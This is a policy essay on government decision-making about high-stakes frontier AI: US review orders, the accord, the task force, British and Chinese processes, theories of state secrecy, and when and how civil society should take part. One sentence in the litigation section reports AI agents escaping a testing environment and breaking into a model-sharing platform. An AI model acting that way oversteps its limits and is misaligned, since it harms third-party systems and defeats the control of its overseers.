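# Civil society inside government decisions on high-stakes AI

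## What an escalation decision is and who makes it today

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2026 several such models proved able to find long-overlooked flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and power companies run on, and governments began to decide, sometimes one model at a time, who may use them and when. Officials make these decisions mostly in private, usually without the public or the organisations that might speak for it. The companies that built the models are usually present, because they hold the models and much of the evidence about them.

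Governments have already faced the question of whether and how to include civil society organisations in decisions about dangerous pathogens, chemical weapons, nuclear power, surveillance and cryptography. For AI, the decision-making processes are new and still developing. The United States built its main review process between June and August 2026, and Britain's prime minister announced a cabinet committee on AI on 30 November.

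### Terms

Civil society means organisations and citizens acting for a public purpose, independent of government and of the companies being governed. It includes consumer groups, civil liberties organisations, religious charities and panels of ordinary citizens, but not industry associations. A research institute that depends on grants from an AI company is a harder case because its purpose may be public but its independence is in doubt.

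An escalation decision is a government decision to respond more seriously to an AI matter, such as by restricting a model or declaring an emergency. Deciding that a particular model has crossed a threshold in a law and now requires action is an escalation decision, whereas passing the law, which sets duties for all developers, is ordinary legislation.

Inside participation means having an officially recognised role in the decision process before the decision is final. The role need not include a vote. For example, someone who receives a model's test results and comments on them while officials can still change their minds is participating inside the process. Suing, lobbying and marching count as outside participation, however much influence they have.

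Much of the evidence in these decisions is classified, meaning that the state restricts its disclosure by law on security grounds. To see it, a person needs a security clearance, which is official permission, given after vetting, to see only the classified information their role requires. A cleared engineer at the Treasury has no right to read the navy's secrets, and a cleared outsider would likewise see only what their defined role required.

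### Levels of response

A government worried about an AI system can, from the mildest response to the most severe, monitor it, require tests, limit access to it, order its withdrawal, declare an emergency or act against a foreign project.

Watching means collecting and sharing information without constraining anyone. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services exchange information about software flaws that AI systems have found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

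The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, partly by attacking them as an adversary would. The United States currently asks developers to test their models but does not require it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions one bill that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft that would add security testing of frontier models.

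Limiting access leaves a model in use but restricts who can use it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted rollout in the summer of 2026. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) counts it among the events of a period when officials relied on pressuring companies and published no criteria. Ordering withdrawal is more disruptive because customers already depend on the model. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, as Hendrix (2026) recounted in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*.

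Declaring an emergency gives officials powers that they lack in ordinary times. In August 2023, for example, President Biden declared a national emergency over advances in sensitive technologies, including AI, by "countries of concern" (in practice China), and used the resulting powers to restrict American investment there. An emergency over a model at home would look quite different. A government might order data centres to disconnect a system that its developer no longer controls.

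Action against a foreign project comes last because another state may retaliate. The mildest form is denying supplies, as the Commerce Department did in October 2022 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. That measure affected a whole national industry. Sanctioning a named laboratory or sabotaging its computers would target a single project and be more dangerous.

Governments can skip levels. The directive that took Anthropic's models offline came ten days after the June 2026 order that set up voluntary reviews. Different officials also make different decisions. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers export controls on commercial technology, the president declares emergencies, and since June the head of an intelligence agency has decided which models warrant special review. A civil society group with a seat in one of these processes may therefore have no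 standing in the others.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. The order's third section covers the review of frontier models. Press summaries have been imprecise about its wording, so it is worth reading the exact text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

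The process begins with a benchmark, meaning a set of tests and a way of scoring them. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark covers hacking and defence against hacking, so the ability to help someone design a pathogen would not bring a model over the threshold. Officials may share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The word "researchers" is the only term in this part of the order that could include people outside both government and the industry, and officials decide whether to share anything with them.

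The Director of the NSA then decides whether a given model is over the threshold. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Everyone the Director must consult is also a government official: the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

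There is a real case for placing the judgment there, because an adversary who knew the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, accepts this point in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). But she objects that the order provides for no unclassified summary to Congress and no role for Congress's auditors, and that civil society organisations that study AI risk cannot learn what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The objection is strongest on consistency, because a vetted outsider could check that two similar models received similar treatment while the test questions stayed secret, and the order has no provision for this.

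Once a model is covered, its developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order places the 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though many accounts describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public release that follows.

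Trusted partners are the organisations that get early access to a covered model. Developers and the government choose them together, and the stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service gives infrastructure companies as the typical example. The text doesn't exclude universities or nonprofits, but it doesn't call for including them either. A nonprofit on the list could use the model but would have no say over whether others should have it. The choice of partners also affects the public, because a hospital with early access can find and repair its weak points before attackers get a similar tool, while a hospital left off the list has to wait. De Mooy noted in August that the criteria for selecting approved organisations were unpublished.

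On paper, all this is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence or clearance before release, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. But it is doubtful how freely they can decline. De Mooy suggests that companies have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying, and they must have taken the withdrawal of Anthropic's models into account. More important for civil society, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so an organisation convinced that the Director had misjudged a model could not sue under the order.

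Biden's 2023 order on AI, as published by GovInfo, told agencies to consider, "as feasible," the views of civil society and labor unions along with those of industry and academia. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. This made less difference than it might seem, because the general instruction didn't guarantee anyone a seat in decisions, access to documents or a deadline for consultation.

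### The framework that the companies saw

The order left the details of the voluntary reviews to a separate framework, due on 1 August. Officials finished it on time, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), and on 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that it was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day the White House presented it to a selected group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

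The order called for a framework designed "with AI developers", but the companies do not appear to have written it. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day's meeting. They may have shaped it indirectly, because Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. Smaller developers had even less chance to shape it. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

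Outsiders therefore know the contents only second-hand. According to Nolan, the framework applies to closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, that show "state-of-the-art" capabilities and present a "national-security risk". A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies are to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. A mixed group of administration officials, with no single agency in charge, then examines it in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would exempt the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, and it leaves some American developers unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

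CBS News reported that the White House had not published the framework by 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, despite requests for its release, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered. Without seeing the framework, a civil society organisation cannot ask for a role at a particular step of the process.

Some members of Congress want to move the decision elsewhere. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, said in remarks quoted in Nolan's newsletter that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

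 A civilian agency would not admit outsiders by itself, but it would have less need to keep most of its work secret.

### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also came to the White House that day, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but did not sign.

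The accord has four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures problems are fixed. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they carry no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the text does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they use.

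The external auditor is the closest thing to an outsider in the accord, but it is not part of civil society. CNA (2026) reported that the six companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year. An auditor hired by the company is not independent of it in the sense used here, even if the auditor is competent and honest, and it reports to the board.

The task force's founders did mention civil society. When Trump announced it on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force, he gave it the job of coordinating the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as with infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the announcement quoted at length in Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*. Four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence;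 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

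The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day term (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counted from that day, the term ends on 12 February 2027. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility, while Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael's committee will probably matter most for escalation decisions because it is to develop the protocols for companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents.

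The White House account of that meeting repeated the promise to consult, but in narrower terms. The task force will engage consumer protection groups and civil liberties advocates, along with developers, other industry interests and law enforcement, "to inform and implement its efforts", as NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* relayed it. The list no longer included religious organisations. Both texts still name civil society, so it is not wholly absent.

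The announcements don't give enough detail to show whether this amounts to inside participation. They name no organisation, reserve no seat and set no date by which anyone must be heard. Engagement could mean a hearing before the protocols are settled or a briefing afterwards. The companies already have a much firmer place, because the 3 December meeting gave them dated commitments to discuss with task force members. The task force has also commissioned its study of AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Almost all of the first 13 members the White House named to the council in March were current or former chief executives of major technology companies (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). To affect the study, consumer and civil liberties groups will have to go through a council that includes almost no one like them.

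### Britain and China

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the British AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, on 30 November while answering questions from a committee of senior members of Parliament. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who meet in confidence and settle policy for the whole government. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* names no other members and no role for civil society. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, is an obvious candidate for membership. He has attended Cabinet since July, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

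Burnham followed a familiar pattern in consulting the leaders of AI companies. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI; the release mentions no such call to a public interest group. But he also asked the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. British outsiders can thus read at least some of the advice behind the prime minister's position, though they have no recognised way to put a response to the committee.

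In China, outsiders could comment on the general rules for generative AI, but officials handle individual cases. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, invited public comment on a draft of the rules in April 2023. Under the final rules, which took effect that August, providers of generative AI services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. It is much less clear who in Beijing would decide to restrict or withdraw a frontier model in a crisis. AP reported that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel between the two governments for handling AI-related incidents.

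The table sets out who takes part in each process, as far as the public record goes.

| Process | Government | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | NSA Director decides which models are covered; other officials advise | Submit models voluntarily; help choose trusted partners | No stated role; officials may share assessments with researchers |
| White House accord | President signed; task force follows implementation | Six signatories run the controls and hire auditors | No stated role |
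| US AI task force | Four officials lead; other senior officials are members | Consulted; already meeting on the accord | Consultation promised; no named groups, seats or dates |
| British AI Cabinet Committee | Prime minister chairs; other members not announced | Leaders spoke with the prime minister | No stated role |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Regulators assess and register services | Submit services for assessment | Public comment on the draft rules in 2023 |

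## Deciding whether outsiders should take part, and at what stage

None of the American, British or Chinese processes gives civil society a defined role in an escalation decision. That may be a flaw or a sensible precaution. The arguments for including outsiders should be considered separately, because some support giving them a role in the decision and others support only an explanation afterwards.

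### The arguments for a place inside

How much risk to accept is partly a question of values. Testers can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but they can't determine by testing whether a small chance of a serious attack is worth accepting so that hospitals can use the same model to repair their software. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take this distinction between measuring risk and accepting it from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society will withstand, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone must act. Setting either one requires deciding which harms count most. Starr described one way of counting in which one person disabled for a year is a greater loss than 365 people disabled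 for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. He thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that having experts also decide whether to accept it was a mark of autocracy.

Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military AI, object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken it upon themselves to judge what risk is acceptable. The same objection applies to the secret threshold for hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. By their account, elected representatives, regulators and experts arrived at American risk thresholds through deliberation. That history is a good reason to take the decision away from engineers, but a weaker reason to give any of it to advocacy groups. It supports including those groups mostly because legislatures have not yet decided what risk from AI is acceptable, which leaves officials and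 companies to decide by default.

Secrecy also lets mistakes go uncorrected. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, argues that secrecy gives the people who collect and process intelligence perverse incentives, because the government can pass the consequences of bad information on to citizens without answering for it. One of his cases is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration defended it partly with classified information that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and links to terrorists, and both claims turned out to be false. Congress and the United Nations had debated the war for months beforehand, but most of the people debating could not check the evidence. An outsider who hears only the conclusion of a model evaluation would be in much the same position.

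An appeals panel of American government officials completely overturned agencies' decisions to classify information in 27% of the cases it reviewed between 1996 and 2012, and partly overturned them in another 41%, according to Aftergood (2014), in *Secrets and Leaks*. These figures suggest that reviewers from outside the agency that made a decision will often disagree with it. They are not an error rate for secret decisions in general, because the panel reviewed only cases that somebody had thought worth appealing.

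Another argument is that people who must live with a decision are owed a say in it. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska describes citizens as co-authors of the policies that bind them, a role they lose when officials decide in secret. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whom Chinen quotes, hold that people who impose their will on others owe them reasons they can understand. A hospital that officials leave off the list of trusted partners is clearly owed such reasons, but it is less clear that it is owed a part in the decision, since a published explanation would meet much of the demand. The argument also gives little help in choosing participants, because frontier AI affects nearly everyone.

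AI companies already have access to government officials. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions in April 2026, and the committee's chairman was holding private roundtables with industry leaders (News, *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models*, 2026). In July, Sam Altman planned to brief the administration and members of Congress on OpenAI's next generation of models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models*, 2026). In August, while the review framework was being developed, technology companies were also pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). This access weakens one common reason for excluding other outsiders, since secrecy cannot require that only government employees see the evidence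 if company employees can handle it.

Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) argue in *Civil Society* that states now depend on private firms at every step of policymaking. They borrow the idea from game theory that adding a player can change an arrangement that serves everyone badly. The analogy proves little, since the new player may be weak or wrong. A government could also correct the imbalance by having less contact with the companies. That would be difficult during testing, because the companies built the models, but much easier when officials choose who gets early access.

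### Whether elected legislators already do this

Elected representatives already oversee secret decisions, and the United States has an elaborate system for briefing them. Under a 1980 law, the president normally notifies the intelligence committees of both houses about covert actions, which are operations abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president may limit advance notice to the "Gang of Eight": the chair and senior minority member of each committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate (Cumming 2010, *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*). For other very sensitive matters, chiefly programmes for collecting intelligence, agencies typically brief only the four committee leaders, usually orally (Rollins and Lange 2012, *"Gang of Four"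 Congressional Intelligence Notifications*).

These legislators come from both parties and, unlike advocacy groups, are elected. But they can do very little with what they hear. Posner's *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This* points out that a few members of Congress knew about torture under President George W. Bush and about the surveillance that Edward Snowden later exposed, and they stopped neither. They could object in private, but the executive could ignore them. Telling the public would have been illegal, except possibly in a speech on the floor of Congress, and they probably feared that it would end the briefings.

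Other legislators know even less. According to Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned of Bush's warrantless wiretapping from the press. Senator Ron Wyden complained, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." The executive also has considerable control over which channel it uses to notify Congress. Dennis Blair, as nominee for Director of National Intelligence, told the same committee that neither the wiretapping nor the CIA's detention programme was a covert action, so the rule limiting notice to eight people should not have applied (Secrecy News). Legislators also get little help from outside. The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that intelligence has no traditional public constituency, so ambitious politicians have few reasons to spend time on it.

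AI decisions fit this system badly. The 1980 law would not require the president to tell the eight leaders about restricting a commercial model at home, because that is not a covert action. Sabotaging a foreign laboratory might qualify. In the April sessions, the committee's staff heard about the models from the companies that make them.

The objection will carry more weight from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, though some future chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. A new House caucus on AI safety, with 19 Democrats and seven Republicans among its founders, plans to have developers,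 officials and independent experts brief lawmakers after security incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Under that plan, outsiders would help elected overseers, which seems right. A legislator who can demand documents, helped by an adviser who knows which ones to ask for, could do much of what advocates want from a seat of their own, though mostly after the decision has been made.

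### Unelected advocates and compromised critics

Nobody elected the nonprofits that would take part in these decisions. The political theorist Rahul Sagar makes a similar point about leakers and the journalists who publish their material, who are "neither elected by the people nor appointed by their representatives" (quoted by Manosevitz in *Secrets and Leaks*). The description applies equally to a consumer group or a religious charity. Advocates sometimes reply, correctly, that nobody elected Anthropic either, but this shows only that the companies have no better claim to a say.

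A more useful reply is that the objection is a strong reason not to hand outsiders the decision, but a weak reason not to hear them before it is made. An adviser whose advice an elected official can refuse takes no authority away from voters, but an organisation with a veto does. Starr's rule that an engineer's job ends with measuring a risk suggests a reasonable limit for advocates too, which is that their job ends with explaining how the people who would bear the risk weigh it.

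The worry about independence is harder to answer. Sagar suggests that a president can earn trust by sharing secrets with people from outside the president's camp, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he put two Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the army and navy departments. Posner, who describes the proposal, expects suspicious citizens to regard such recruits as compromised. Even an honest recruit who has seen classified evidence can no longer argue freely in public, and may end up like the briefed legislators, informed but unable to say so. A campaign may therefore lose its best public advocate by sending that person inside. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro call for lasting funding to protect civil society's independence, which would reduce financial pressure but would not free recruits to speak. It is safer for some organisations to take a role inside while others stay out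 and keep criticising, provided that officials do not present the participation of some as consent from the rest.

### Thompson's test and Sagar's doubts

These disputes rest on an older one about whether secrecy can be democratic at all. Thompson thought it could, under certain conditions. Thompson (1999), *Democratic Secrecy*, starts from the dilemma that citizens cannot judge certain policies, because judging them openly would defeat them. Voters need information to hold officials to account, but they may also want policies that work only in secret. According to *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Thompson defends secrecy on two grounds. The first is necessity. The second is "second order publicity about first order secrecy", which means that a government may keep a secret if it argues openly for keeping secrets of that kind.

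Gutmann and Thompson gave a more exact version in 1996, which Sagar quotes. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Citizens judge the policy in advance and examine the details after officials have carried it out. The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 does fairly well on this test, because Americans know from the published order that the benchmark exists and is secret, so they can argue about whether it should be secret. The unpublished framework for voluntary reviews does badly, because outsiders can't judge a policy in advance without knowing what it is.

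Officials usually defend secrecy as necessary. Mokrosinska doubts that necessity can be enough, because each unforeseen threat gives officials a reason to lower the bar for secrecy again. British ministers used a power meant for exceptional cases to block the release of Cabinet minutes about Iraq. The Information Commissioner observed that, on their reasoning, the most significant minutes would always be exceptional. Mokrosinska concludes that a community can at most vindicate a secret emergency measure afterwards, if it finds no reason to regret it, and that necessity cannot give the measure authority beforehand. If she is right, such measures depend heavily on review after the event.

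Sagar accepts that states need secrets but doubts that Thompson's test can regulate them. The executive has to judge whether giving public reasons would itself do harm, an arrangement he compares to asking a suspect to supply the evidence. Some secrets also lose their value once officials admit that they exist. When officials do give reasons, these may be too general to be useful. His example is the American intelligence budget, whose details officials withheld for decades. The example is dated because Congress later overturned long-standing barriers to disclosing that budget, as Aftergood notes.

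In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar also doubts that independent checks would work. He imagines a court or expert panel that would settle disputes between the president and Congress over access to secrets, and he summarises his objections in *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"* (2013). Such a panel would lack the political knowledge to tell a cover-up from delicate diplomacy. It could not weigh harms objectively, because a member who prizes public participation would judge them differently from one who puts security first. Political forces would also try to bring it under the control of the interests it was supposed to check, and its secrecy would keep the public from finding out whether they had succeeded. After Snowden's disclosures, for example, many people who learned that a secret court had approved the NSA's programmes distrusted the court too. Sagar reluctantly settles on leaks to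 the press as the only credible check.

Many of these objections apply more to a neutral referee than to civil society advisers. A person who checks whether two similar models received similar treatment needs the rule and the test results, and seldom needs to know the president's diplomatic plans. A consumer advocate doesn't claim to be neutral, and disagreement about values is a reason to hear several advisers instead of trusting one. The concern about capture remains, because an advocate who leaves a closed meeting and declares the decision sound is asking the public for the same blind trust as the official did.

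Aftergood thinks Sagar gives up on reform too early. Besides the appeals panel, he points to a 1992 law under which independent reviewers helped release millions of pages about the Kennedy assassination, often over the objections of the agencies that had classified them. Outside review worked well there partly because the assassination was almost thirty years in the past and little urgency or danger remained.

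### Suing instead

Groups without a place in the process can go to court. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, 2026). They also ask the court to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own, according to Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*.

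The suit makes a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance (roughly, harm to the community's health or property) and violating state policies on safe AI development and on protecting computers from intrusion. They cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. To show that they were harmed themselves, they say they had to divert resources from other planned work, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reported.

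The plaintiffs' evidence is public. It includes the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a November filing in which Anthropic told the American securities regulator that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The plaintiffs therefore do not need to force the government to disclose secrets. Litigants who try usually fail because judges defer to officials on national security.

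The case is only weeks old, and the press has reported no ruling on the injunction. An earlier suit suggests a likely defence. A Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show that they were safe. According to the plaintiff's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. State governments are also going to court. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending when the nonprofits sued (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards, though it is unclear whether the filing influenced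 the pause.

Suing lets the plaintiffs choose their moment, act without an invitation and say what they like in public. But they have sued companies, so even a complete victory would not change the NSA Director's judgements or the lists of trusted partners. A judge can decide whether the companies are breaking California law, but is badly placed to work out how much hacking ability is tolerable or which hospitals should get a model early. Someone inside the process could argue for moving a threshold slightly or adding a name to a list.

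### Four stages

Whether outsiders should take part depends on the stage. Officials write the rules, assess a warning about a particular model, decide what to do and, in a good system, review the decision afterwards.

Rule-writing usually leaves outsiders weeks or months to take part, as it did for the American benchmark. The main questions are about values, such as which dangers should count and how long an emergency measure may last, and people can discuss them without learning what any unreleased model can do. Congress has begun to address some of these questions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, one of which would also require a licence before release. If groups wait for a crisis before asking to take part, others will already have set the threshold.

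At the next stage, assessment, involving many outsiders would add little. The evidence may show an attacker how to use the model, and each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. A planned review under Executive Order 14409 can take weeks, but an escape like the one in July might leave officials only hours. A few vetted specialists could still catch a faulty test or an unsupported inference. Outsiders have a still narrower role in the decision itself, because an elected or appointed official has to answer for the choice and delay can do harm. But officials may not know who will suffer, and outsiders could tell them, for example, that a charity's crisis line runs on the model they are about to withdraw.

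During review, outsiders again have time to contribute, and often more freedom to do so. Once companies have repaired a software flaw, describing it helps attackers less. Customers can explain how a withdrawal affected them, and independent researchers can compare the official reasons with what happened. Sagar's warnings apply here. Officials destroyed documents during the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan-era scandal over secret arms sales, and an executive that controls declassification can stall an inquiry for years. Before anyone has a mistake to hide, the rules should therefore set the date of the review and specify which records officials must keep.

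Broad participation is therefore easiest to justify at the first and last stages, where value judgements and hindsight matter most and secrecy matters least. These are also the two stages at which Gutmann and Thompson expect citizens to judge. One could object that power lies in the middle stages, where a government facing an unforeseen crisis can claim that its own rules no longer fit. That is a good reason to have a few trusted outsiders present during assessment and decision, but it does not justify a large forum there.

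| Stage | Time available | Need for secrecy | What outsiders can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Weeks to months | Low, except for test questions and known weaknesses | Views on acceptable harm; interests that officials and companies have overlooked |
| Assessing a warning | Up to 30 days in a planned US review; perhaps hours after an incident | High | Checks on tests and reasoning by a few vetted specialists |
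| Deciding | Hours to weeks | High until officials announce the measure | Knowledge of who would bear the costs; pressure for written reasons |
| Reviewing afterwards | Months or longer | Lower, and falling as companies repair flaws | Evidence of actual effects; comparison with the original reasons and with similar cases |

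## Choosing who takes part

The stages from rule-writing to review call for different people. A specialist at a nonprofit may spot a flaw in a test of an AI system's hacking ability, which ordinary citizens will rarely do. But the specialist has no special claim to decide how much risk hospital patients should bear, and ordinary citizens can weigh that risk too. Officials can also get the answer they want by inviting outsiders who are likely to give it, so the selection method matters as much as the kind of person selected.

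### Experts, affected people and citizens chosen by lot

Expert organisations, such as digital rights groups and nonprofit testing labs, know how models work and how officials have used similar powers before. They can start at once, which matters in a 30-day review. But they answer to their boards and, in practice, to their donors, and few have members who could vote the leadership out. Amber Miller, who heads the Hewlett Foundation, argues in RealClearPolicy's *AI Governance Gap Needs Oversight* that independent institutions offer expertise beholden to neither government nor industry, though they may still be beholden to foundations. Hewlett itself has begun funding work on technological surprise and cyberattacks at Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University.

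A government can keep officials from inviting only agreeable experts by having someone else choose. It can publish its criteria, accept nominations from anyone and have a separate panel choose, or it can let civil society groups elect their own representatives. Groups that follow digital policy at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, elect theirs through a joint council. The drawback of elections is that established organisations tend to vote for each other.

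People from affected communities know what a measure will do in practice. The person who runs computers at a rural hospital knows how many weeks it takes to install a software fix, and a blind person who uses a model to read letters knows what they would lose if it were withdrawn. Since frontier AI affects nearly everyone, officials have to identify the affected community separately for each type of measure. For example, a withdrawal hurts existing customers, while a staged release hurts organisations left off the early list. A delegate from a union or a patients' association answers to members who can replace them, but a patient whom a ministry invites personally answers to nobody, and the ministry can easily pick one who will agree with it. The Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, avoids this problem by reserving a board seat for people living with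 the diseases and letting that constituency choose its delegate.

Citizens chosen by lot usually know little about AI at the start, but they have no donors to please and no career in the field to protect. Because they answer to nobody, they are hard to lobby but also hard to hold to account. A lottery is the strongest protection against hand-picking, though officials can still influence the result by choosing which question to ask and which experts to invite.

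Lotteries can also miss small groups. If a community makes up 1% of the population, a purely random panel of 100 people has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of its members. Organisers can set quotas, but only for a few characteristics at once. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) describes a policy brief that urges the EU to design its assemblies around people who face several disadvantages together. When a decision heavily affects one small group, it is simpler to reserve a seat for that group.

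| Participants | What they know | Whom they answer to | How to prevent hand-picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert organisations | Technology, law, past use of similar powers | Boards and donors; sometimes members | Open nominations and a separate selection panel, or election by their peers |
| Affected communities | Practical effects of a measure | Members, if an organisation sends them | The community chooses its own delegate |
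| Citizens chosen by lot | Everyday life across the population; little about AI at first | Nobody | Public lottery; balanced briefing that officials do not control |

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

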